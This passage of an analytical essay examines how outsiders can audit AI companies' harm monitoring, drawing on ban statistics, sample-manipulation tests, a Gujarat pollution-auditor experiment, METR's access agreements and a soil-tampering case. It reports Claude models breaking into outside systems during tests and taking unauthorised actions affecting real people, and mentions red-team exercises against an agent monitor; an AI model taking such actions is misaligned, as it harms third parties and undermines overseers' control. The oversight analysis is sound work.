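|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These figures count the actions Anthropic took on violations it detected. To estimate prevalence from them, we would need the number of active accounts, which the page doesn't give, and the share of violations that went undetected. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily, and they advise against calculating frequencies from such reports.

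At least six explanations fit the jump, and several could be true together:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude has more users | No total on the page | Active accounts in each period |
| A larger share of users break the rules | None in the ban figures | A random sample of accounts from each period, judged by the same criteria |
| Detection improved | New identity checks in April 2026 | Bans by detection method; the old detection system run on new accounts |
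| Anthropic enforces more rules, or enforces them more strictly | A wider description of the rules; more effort against users in unsupported regions | Bans by reason |
| The same people open more accounts | One network with over 20,000 accounts | Bans grouped by operator; how much each account was used before its ban |
| Anthropic bans more innocent users | A larger share of successful appeals | A second review of randomly chosen bans by people who don't know the first decision |

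The identity checks are probably a small part of the answer. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the checks apply to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse.

The rules are a more promising explanation. In August 2025 Anthropic's page mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it also mentioned the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so some users may have been banned for living in unsupported regions. But this wording was already in place when Anthropic published the 1.45 million figure, so it can't explain the later jump unless enforcement also changed. The Free Press Journal describes tighter action against Chinese users who reach Claude through relay services, although some of it may have come too late to affect the first half of the year.

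Such services can create very large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks that resell access to Claude, including to companies that use its answers to train their own models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced those that Anthropic banned. About 500 networks of that size would explain the whole increase. Faster banning alone could also raise the count, if each ban leads the operator to open another account.

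The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, which suggests that wrongful bans have increased. But the appeals don show how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrongful, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Some innocent users don't bother, and a fraudster with thousands of accounts might appeal automatically.

An eightfold rise within six months is easier to explain by changes in enforcement and mass-produced accounts than by eight times as many people misusing Claude. The count had fallen earlier, while AI use was growing quickly, which also suggests that it depends on more than how many people misuse Claude. But without the data in the right-hand column, this is a guess.

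Anthropic gives a partial breakdown by detection method for one kind of abuse, child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for this material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. If Anthropic published the same breakdown every time, readers could see whether a rise came from a new detection method. Comparing these figures with the previous period's is difficult because for the second half of 2025 the company counted 5,005 "pieces of content" rather than reports, and one report may cover several pieces.

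The company's filing to go public in October 2026 estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Because the denominator is revenue, the figure is more useful for judging how much the company earns from violations than how common they are. One large reseller counts for as much as thousands of small subscribers. The estimate also covers only detected violations, and Anthropic warned that it may change as its monitoring improves.

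Published case studies don't show how common misuse is either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. That is a sensible way to choose what to warn people about, but not a sound basis for calculating percentages.

### When the audited company chooses the sample

All the formulas above assume a random draw. An outside auditor may instead receive a set of records that the company picked, and has to decide whether to trust it. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied this problem for audits of discrimination, with three parties:

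- The audited company holds the full dataset and the model, and hands over part of the data.
- The auditor sees only that part and calculates a measure of fairness from it.
- The supervisor, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can demand the full dataset and check whether the part was representative.

Their main measure is the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable decisions in the worse-treated group divided by the rate in the other group. If a bank's model approves 30% of women's loan applications and 50% of men's, the ratio is 0.6. Regulators often require at least 0.8.

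Checking the sample is worthwhile even when a supervisor has the full data and could calculate the true ratio directly, because in the paper's framework the company is liable for handing over a misleading subset as well as for an unfair model. With AI transcripts, a supervisor may also have all the records but be unable to judge them all, because each one needs a careful reading.

### Two kinds of test

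One kind of test compares the distribution of some feature in the sample with its distribution in the full data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by looking for the largest gap between two running totals. Suppose that 60% of all transcripts have fewer than 1,000 words, but 68% of those in the sample do, and that the gap is smaller at every other length. The test statistic is then

*D* = largest gap between the two cumulative shares = 0.08.

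In a random sample of 1,000, *D* would exceed about 0.043 only 5% of the time, so this sample contains suspiciously many short transcripts.

The other kind of test calculates its threshold from the full data. The supervisor chooses a measure of distance between two sets of records and calculates the distance *d* between the sample and the full data. A computer then draws, say, 1,000 random samples of the same size from the full data and calculates each one's distance from the full data. If *d* is larger than 95% of these distances, the company's sample is less like the full data than a random one would normally be.

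Several distances are possible. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the records, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how common each kind of record is in the two sets:

*D*(sample, full) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of kind *i* in the sample and *q*ᵢ its share in the full data. It is zero if all the shares agree, and infinite if the sample contains a kind of record that the full data lacks.

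The simplest case is a single rate. Suppose the supervisor knows that 1% of all transcripts show a certain harm, and the rate in the company's sample is 0.6%. The difference, in units of the typical random error, is

*z* = (0.006 − 0.01) / √(0.01 × 0.99 / *n*).

With 1,000 transcripts, *z* is about −1.3. The sample contains six harmful transcripts where the supervisor expected ten. About one honest random sample in eight would contain six or fewer, so the low count proves nothing. With 10,000 transcripts, *z* is about −4.0, and only about one honest random sample in 100,000 would have a harm rate of 0.6% or less.

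At the usual 95% level, a sample fails when *z* is beyond about ±1.96. With 1,000 transcripts, a sample could show a rate as low as 0.4% and still pass. With 10,000 the limit is about 0.8%, and with 100,000 it is 0.94%. A misleading sample can still pass the test, but a larger sample limits how misleading it can be.

A sample that fails isn't proof of cheating either. Perhaps one data centre's logs were missing, or the company left out a product because its contract with the auditor allowed it to. The supervisor should ask how the company drew it and then get another sample.

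### Larger samples and several tests

Lafargue and colleagues tried seven tests on seven datasets, most of them about income, work and travel in the United States. They found that misleading samples can pass such tests, especially if the company knows which tests the supervisor will run. The researchers assumed the company knows this, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what an auditor would usually encounter.

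Sample size strongly affected how far the ratio could be raised without detection. In one census dataset with a true ratio of 0.30, a sample of 10% of the data could show a ratio of up to 0.54 without failing any of the seven tests, and a 20% sample could show up to 0.42. In a dataset on public health coverage, a 10% sample could raise the ratio from 0.32 to 0.35, and a 20% sample couldn't raise it at all. But in three of the seven datasets, even a 20% sample could reach the required 0.8 without detection.

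In two of these three, the true ratio was already close to 0.7, so the company needed only a small change. In the third, which concerned bank fraud, the true ratio was only 0.35. But the outcome occurred in about 1% of records, so a few records could change the ratio a lot while barely affecting the overall distribution. This is discouraging for AI monitoring, where serious harms are usually much rarer than 1%.

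The percentages shouldn't be copied into a rule for AI companies. The datasets had 5,000 or 20,000 people, so a 20% sample meant 1,000 or 4,000 records. For a provider with 100 million transcripts, it would mean 20 million. As the *z* formula shows, the number of records in the sample matters most, as long as they are a small part of the whole.

Combining tests also helped, because samples that passed one test often failed another. But each added test also raises the chance of rejecting an honest sample. Each test wrongly rejects 5% of honest samples, so if seven tests were independent, an honest company would fail at least one of them 30% of the time. The true figure is lower because the tests overlap, but a supervisor who treats any single failure as suspicious should set a stricter threshold for each test. Dividing the 5% by seven, so that each test rejects about 0.7% of honest samples,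 keeps an honest company's chance of failing any test below 5%.

Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to require large samples and several tests, and to keep the right to see the full data or request more. They consider sample size the most effective way to limit manipulation in practice, and also advise against letting the audited company choose the subset freely. Where an auditor can insist on a random draw that the company can't influence, this may achieve more than a larger sample, because it prevents the manipulated selection that the tests are meant to detect.

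### What carries over to transcripts

These experiments used tables that listed each person's age, income and a yes-or-no decision. Conversations have no such columns. A computer can convert text into numbers and measure distances between them, but Lafargue and colleagues warn that a simple distance may not reflect meaning. "How do I get into my account?" and "How do I get into her account?" differ by one word, while two requests for the same attack code may share almost no words.

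A partial solution is to use a neural network that places items with similar meanings close together. The researchers tried this with photographs of celebrities. In most settings, misleading 10% samples could show a nearly perfect ratio of 0.95 or more without being detected, whereas 20% samples always stayed below 0.7. Larger samples therefore help with photographs as well as tables, but the same figures may not hold for conversations.

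The greater difficulty is that nobody knows the true rate of harm in the full set of transcripts. The *z* test above assumed a known rate of 1%, but to get that figure the supervisor would need a large random sample of its own, which would make the company's sample unnecessary. The supervisor can easily compare the sample with the full set on everything a computer records about each conversation, such as its date, length, product and monitor score, and whether the model used tools.

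The test is more sensitive when it uses features that aren't too rare. Suppose the monitor flags 0.2% of all transcripts but only 0.12% of those in a sample of 10,000. That is 12 flags instead of the expected 20, so *z* is about −1.8 and the sample passes. If the supervisor looks at the highest-scoring 5% of all transcripts and finds that they make up only 4% of the sample, *z* is about −4.6. This broader comparison shows that the sample has too few suspicious conversations, even though most of the conversations in that top 5% are harmless.

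A sample can match the full data on all these features and still contain too few harmful conversations, if those conversations look ordinary to the monitor. These tests also all compare the sample with the dataset that the company calls complete, so none would have revealed the contractor platforms missing from Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The supervisor should therefore start by comparing that dataset with the servers' count of generated text.

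## Who appoints the reviewer and sets the terms of access

An auditor who finds too few suspicious conversations in a company's sample must also be willing to report it. If the company chose and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract over an unwelcome report. It is hard to tell how often this affects what auditors write, because usually nobody repeats their measurements. In Gujarat, India, four economists had other people repeat auditors' measurements and changed how about half of the audited factories got their auditors.

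### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires an audit firm, whose staff should visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so a firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for filing false reports.

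These safeguards did little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories that had to hire private auditors in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 of these, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

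- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated ones got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

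Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

### Reported and re-measured pollution

The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of this limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, the colleges should have found the same cluster just below the limit.

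Across all the pollutants, the results were approximately as follows:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| When re-measured | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Auditors under the new rules still reported particle levels just below the limit at 39% of factories, while the colleges found such levels at 14%.

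The researchers could rule out better auditors joining the scheme as the cause of the improvement, because 15 of the 34 firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. When they compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories that hadn't hired it than at factories that had.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

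The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts and many of them remained over the limits. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

Because each factory got the reforms as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There is some evidence on individual parts, but it is weaker than the main result because they weren't randomised separately. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, with no such jump under the old rules. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after the colleges had repeated one of their readings. The parts probably also depend on each other. A fixed fee does little good if factories can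 still pick a lenient auditor, or if it is too low to pay for the sampling, even when auditors are randomly assigned.

Under the new rules, auditors still booked their visits in advance, so a factory could clean up for the day. Roughly three in ten factories filed no audit in a typical year under either set of rules. Two years may also be too short for factories and auditors to find ways around a new system.

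The honest reports also went to a regulator that had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of these factories in the year before the study. An AI company might respond much less to an honest review that nobody acts on.

### Three research teams and 750,000 conversations

AI companies publish reports on how people use their products, but outsiders can't check them. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. In 2026 Anthropic partly addressed this complaint with a pilot that let METR and two university laboratories, at Stanford and Oxford, run their own studies on Claude usage data.

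The researchers never saw a conversation. They wrote questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?", and Claude answered them for each conversation in a sample. Software then sorted the answers to open-ended questions into groups called clusters, and the researchers received a description of each cluster and the number of conversations in it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the terms in enough detail to work out who made each decision:

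| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which researchers take part | Anthropic, which picked groups it already knew and trusted |
| What to ask | The researchers, with technical help and a legal review from Anthropic |
| Sampling frame | Anthropic: users on Free, Pro and Max plans, with no Team, Enterprise or API customers |
| Time window | Anthropic: part of April and May 2026 |
| The draw | Anthropic's software: a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations for each group |
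| Reading the conversations | Claude |
| What to redact | Anthropic's Societal Impacts team |
| Conclusions and publication | The researchers, after Anthropic had checked their drafts for accuracy |

The researchers seem to have been free to publish their findings. Anthropic could object only on grounds of user privacy, company secrets, inaccuracy, or information that would help people break its rules. It asked for some corrections to how the researchers described its software, but did not ask them to change their conclusions. It also released the data they had received, so others can reanalyse them. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work to Claude, more than earlier research had suggested. Anthropic acknowledged that its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design.

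Redactions removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic told the researchers the reason for each redaction. It shared most of the clusters that described misuse and withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards, which is a sensible distinction. But a harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 could fall entirely within the redacted clusters, which cover at least 30 times as many conversations. Anthropic also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading answers, and the 3.3% doesn't include this.

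The sampling frame limits the studies much more than the redactions do. The studies left out API traffic, so they missed businesses that build their own products and agents on Claude. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and included only consumers who had agreed to let the company train on their data. Anthropic may have had little choice, since contracts with business customers often restrict what a provider may do with their records. Still, the remaining conversations can't show how often Claude causes harm in a bank or a hospital.

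The pilot was also not designed to measure harm. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to find a problem in any conversation if the question assumes there is one, and that the cluster descriptions can be exaggerated. It strongly recommends against using clusters to estimate how common a behaviour is. When its own staff use the tool, they may spend weeks rewording their questions. The outside researchers had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The researchers could not have discovered this themselves, because they could not see the conversations behind a category.

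### Privacy and the rarest cases

Privacy is the main argument for keeping outsiders away from the conversations, and Anthropic tested how well its method protects users' privacy. The company gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. The team couldn't identify anyone, although they connected one cluster with a popular open-source project.

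The method achieves this partly by dropping every cluster with too few users or conversations. After the Imperial test, Anthropic said it would raise these minimums substantially. Higher minimums make sense for research on how people use AI at work. But if 15 people in a sample had tried to get help with an attack and the minimum were 20, researchers looking for serious misuse would miss the case they most needed to see.

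A review of harm could instead protect privacy by letting a few vetted people read a small random sample on the company's premises and take away only their counts. But even to rule out a prevalence above 0.1%, strangers would have to read about 3,000 people's conversations, which some users would mind much more than having software process a quarter of a million. Whether that is acceptable probably depends on the harm, since it is easier to justify for biological weapons than for bad tax advice.

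Some useful reviews need no customer conversations. In October 2026, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, finished a three-week attempt to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, also includes a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. Such tests can reveal what a monitor would miss, but they can't measure how much it has already missed.

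### METR's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents

On September 9, 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* announced that METR would independently investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The terms are much broader than those of the research pilot. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

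Access to other periods matters because Anthropic's first search missed an incident three months older than the ones it found. If METR could see only the days of the known incidents, it could explain those incidents but couldn't look for a fifth. Permission for employees to talk is equally useful, because an engineer might mention that a whole folder is missing, which an investigator couldn't learn from transcripts alone.

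The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary, but either side could end the work by refusing an extension. Eight weeks from the announcement would have been November 4. In late November, METR's list of updates still contained no report on the incidents. This is weak evidence that METR hadn't published one, since the list leaves out some of its other work. A longer investigation might also mean a more careful one.

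### How much the terms can vary

METR has worked with AI companies under quite different terms within a single year, so "METR reviewed it" can mean several things.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public evidence. According to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, they could decide which of this evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

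For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR could also test the model for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic had the same opportunity to edit before METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 in November. Both evaluations were unpaid.

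In October, three METR researchers reviewed the chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They call their work relatively lightweight and say they based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

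The deepest access was for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
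| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public evidence | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Mostly information supplied by Anthropic; the model for ten business days | Review and edit the summary |
| Review of the Risk Report's misalignment chapter | The internal Risk Report only | Veto or redact |
| Assessment of research speed | Extensive internal information | Redact, but METR could say so |

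A reviewer who sees only a company's report can usefully judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. In May 2026, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger of AI automating research. METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but found that the report hadn't adequately supported that conclusion. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

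However, the same kind of review is almost useless when a company leaves something out, deliberately or not. Anthropic's February report omitted the contractor platforms that had no biology filters, and reading it more carefully wouldn't have revealed them. A reviewer who sees non-public evidence can have the same difficulty. For METR's 2025 review of another Anthropic risk report, Anthropic supplied such evidence through existing documents, written answers and interviews, but an employee who didn't know about a gap could not have mentioned it.

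### Trade secrets and what to do about redactions

Anthropic said its redactions in the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason in a study of research speed, because the most informative evidence is likely to be what a competitor would most like to know. The public can't see this evidence and has to trust METR's reading of it, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

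METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't see the withheld evidence, but they know which conclusions they have to take on trust. A clause granting this right places little burden on an honest company, so every access agreement should include one.

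The trade-secret argument is much weaker for harm monitoring. The number of harmful transcripts in each stratum, or the share that the monitors read, would hardly help a rival train a better model. These figures might embarrass a company or put off customers, but embarrassment shouldn't be grounds for redaction under an agreement.

### Six outsiders in the office

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It said it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic, and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes'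 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

If this access extends to the stored transcripts, the evaluators could choose their own records instead of asking Anthropic for a set and then testing whether it is representative. They could also check the stored transcripts against the servers' count of generated text.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the announcement, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

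METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove the problem. The field is small, and people who understand these systems well enough to review them have often worked, studied or lived with the people who build them. A rule as strict as the accountants' might therefore leave hardly any qualified reviewers.

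METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which counts against the idea that it simply approves what the company writes. It would also lose much of its value to donors and readers if people thought it lenient. The auditors in Gujarat had little such reputation to protect, and leniency brought them customers. But nobody has repeated METR's work as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings, so its accuracy is a matter of judgement.

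The point about revocable access is harder to answer. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money for its evaluations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it can't investigate a company that won't let it in. Its position is roughly that of a Gujarat auditor who is paid from a central pool but whom the factory can still replace. Duflo and colleagues expected this combination to fail because factories would keep shopping for favourable auditors. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors after a critical report, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access or let an agreement expire. Doing so would probably bring Anthropic bad publicity, which gives METR some protection, though less than a legal right would.

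### The reviewer's own security

Every outside reviewer with access to transcripts or unreleased models is a new target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case. It considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

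This is a good reason to have reviewers work on the company's own machines, so that transcripts don't end up in a second, less protected place. But the company may then see which records the reviewers open and what they search for. As with Meta and the regulators' keywords, it could learn where the reviewers are likely to look next. An agreement can reduce this risk by letting only security staff, and not the teams under review, open the logs of reviewers' searches.

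### When the reviewer works for a government

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so AI companies can't dismiss it or stop paying its staff. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5, the institute chose the task, ran the model and kept its own records. It published an incident report on August 4, 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the model had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

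The episode also shows that reviewers can have their own failures to report. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice in such tests until then. It had the same motive as a company to play down what happened, but it published anyway. If a reviewer investigates an incident that its own set-up helped to cause, someone else should check the account. Both the institute and Anthropic published further investigations in October.

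Government reviewers have other weaknesses. Ministers can cut their budgets or discourage findings that would upset an important industry, and public salaries make it hard to compete with AI companies for experts. Citizens may also object more strongly to a government reading their conversations than to a non-profit doing so, because a government can prosecute them. Public employment doesn't guarantee diligence either. Gujarat's regulator accepted misleading audits for years, even though it knew they were unreliable.

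### Paying reviewers from a common pool

The Gujarat scheme suggests a middle option between reviewers hired by the company and reviewers employed by the government. AI providers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue or traffic. A body outside the industry would use the fund to appoint reviewers at a fixed fee, and no company could refuse the reviewer it was assigned. Unlike direct payment, this wouldn't reward reviewers for leniency, though companies would still bear the cost. Reviewers would also have a steadier income than donations provide, and donors wouldn't choose what gets reviewed.

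Random assignment would be difficult because only a few organisations could now review a leading AI company, whereas Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year. A lottery between two or three candidates adds little. A new reviewer might also need months to understand a company's systems, and would then be replaced at the end of the year. It may be better to give each company a lead reviewer for a fixed term of several years and randomly assign the people who check that reviewer's work.

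Such checks would be easier for transcripts than for factories. Wastewater may change before someone returns to measure it, so an honest auditor and an honest checker can get different results, whereas a stored transcript stays the same. A second team could reread a random 20% of the transcripts without knowing the first team's verdicts. If a reviewer had deliberately passed ten harmful transcripts as harmless, the second team would have about an 89% chance of rereading at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

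I would be wary of copying the accuracy payments directly.

Gujarat's auditors measured quantities that a laboratory could check, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a conversation is harmful. If reviewers earned more for agreeing with the second team, they would learn to give the verdict they expected from most people, and might stop reporting unusual cases. It would be safer to base bonuses on how accurately reviewers judge test transcripts with known correct answers, mixed in among the real ones.

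A pool needs either a law or an agreement among competitors, and may take years to set up. In the meantime, a company can make its own agreement with a reviewer harder to abandon quietly. It could fix the length of the reviewer's access in advance, let the reviewer alone decide whether to extend it up to a stated limit, and promise to publish its reasons if it ends access early. The company could still dismiss the reviewer, but customers and regulators would find out.

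## Random draws and records that reveal tampering

A reviewer working inside an AI company still has to trust that the records they see are the ones the system produced. Someone with access to the database could delete a damaging transcript or swap it for a harmless one, and the reviewer's random sample would then come from the altered records. People who collect soil samples can tamper with them in a similar way, and some did at a former naval shipyard in San Francisco.

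The Hunters Point shipyard is contaminated partly because of Cold War radiological experiments, and in 1989 it came under Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites. The Navy hired the engineering firm Tetra Tech EC to find and remove radioactive soil so that San Francisco could redevelop the land. ENR's *Tetra Tech-U.S. Cleanup Dispute in San Francisco Grows* puts the contracts at $261 million. Workers took soil from marked areas called survey units, bagged and labelled it, and sent it to a laboratory. If a sample was too radioactive, they had to clean the area further and test again until every sample passed.

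In 2012 two supervisors, Justin Hubbard and Stephen Rolfe, substituted clean dirt for soil samples to pass survey units more quickly. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Radiation Control Technician Supervisors Sentenced For Falsifying Former Hunter's Point Naval Shipyard* (2018) summarises what they admitted. Hubbard drove his company truck to a spot outside the survey unit, filled a bucket with clean dirt, and put bar-code stickers on the bags that gave the wrong location. He did this for four survey units on May 31 alone. Rolfe told his team to fetch clean dirt on about twenty occasions. The laboratory could have measured every bag perfectly without detecting the substitution. Both men pleaded guilty to falsifying records, and a judge sentenced each to eight months in prison, with fines of $10,000 and $2,000.

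### How much of the data became suspect

The Navy noticed discrepancies in 2012 through its own quality control. According to the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2016), the Navy identified the false records before it released any buildings or land based on them. The regulator proposed a $7,000 fine, then dropped it in return for staff training, an outside assessment of the company's safety culture and three years of third-party quality reviews.

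Former workers alleged that the cheating went much further. The U.S. Navy reviewed more than 900,000 results and concluded that the contractor's data were unreliable. For two areas, Parcels B and G, EPA (2017) and two California agencies then checked the Navy's review:

| Area | Soil survey units the Navy wanted to resample | Suspect units after the regulators' review |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel B | 15% | 90% |
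| Parcel G | 49% | 97% |

The U.S. Navy explained that it had counted only signs of possible falsification, while the regulators also counted poor quality control, such as missing scans. These percentages therefore don't mean that somebody faked samples in nearly every unit. Both sides agreed to retest everywhere Tetra Tech had done radiological work. Two men had confessed to about twenty swaps, but the records were no longer credible, so nobody could tell which of the remaining ones were sound.

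The data contained clues to the tampering that someone could have spotted without digging up more soil. Workers were supposed to take extra samples where a scanner gave its highest readings, yet in a few trenches these samples were less radioactive than the ones from random spots. Some sets of readings varied so little that the workers had probably not moved between locations. In Parcel B, some samples had different weights at the on-site and off-site laboratories, although they should have been the same soil.

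The Navy suggested reanalysing old samples it had kept, but EPA rejected them as evidence of what was in the ground. Most samples had no recorded satellite coordinates, so nobody could confirm where the soil came from. Some forms showing who had held the samples were missing, and the Navy had confirmed that others were false. Former workers also said samples had spilled on the floor of the storage building.

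In August 2026, nearly 13 years after the first whistleblower suit, a federal judge approved a $57 million False Claims Act settlement with Tetra Tech (Daily Journal, *Judge approves $57M Tetra Tech False Claims Act settlement*, 2026). Seven former workers share nearly $12 million of it. A judge had rejected a settlement of the same size in November 2025 (Lotshaw, *Calif. Judge Rejects $57M Deal On Former Navy Site's Cleanup*, 2025). Tetra Tech had also agreed in 2025 to pay $40 million under the Superfund law, and the clean-up of the former Navy site may take another decade (Mission Local, 2026).

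How high the responsibility went remains in dispute. The government alleged that Tetra Tech itself instructed technicians to swap samples and falsified scans in its database, according to Peoples Gazette's *Tetra Tech to pay $57 million over falsifying soil test results* (2026). The company had argued in court that the claims came mainly from the two supervisors' samples, and that it and the Navy had dealt with those.

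### Seals, signatures and second samples

The standard defence against tampering is chain of custody. EPA's *CLP Sampler's Guide* (2020), written for Superfund sites, counts a sample as under custody if the responsible person has it in hand or in view, has sealed it, or has put it in a secured place. The old and new custodians both sign at every hand-over. A sticky seal across the lid tears if anyone opens the container. Samplers correct a mistake in the logbook by drawing a line through it and adding their initials and the date, so the original entry stays visible. The laboratory never receives the name or address of the site.

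None of this would have stopped Hubbard. He could have sealed the clean soil, signed for it and followed the handover procedure, and the wrong soil would have reached the laboratory with its paperwork in order.

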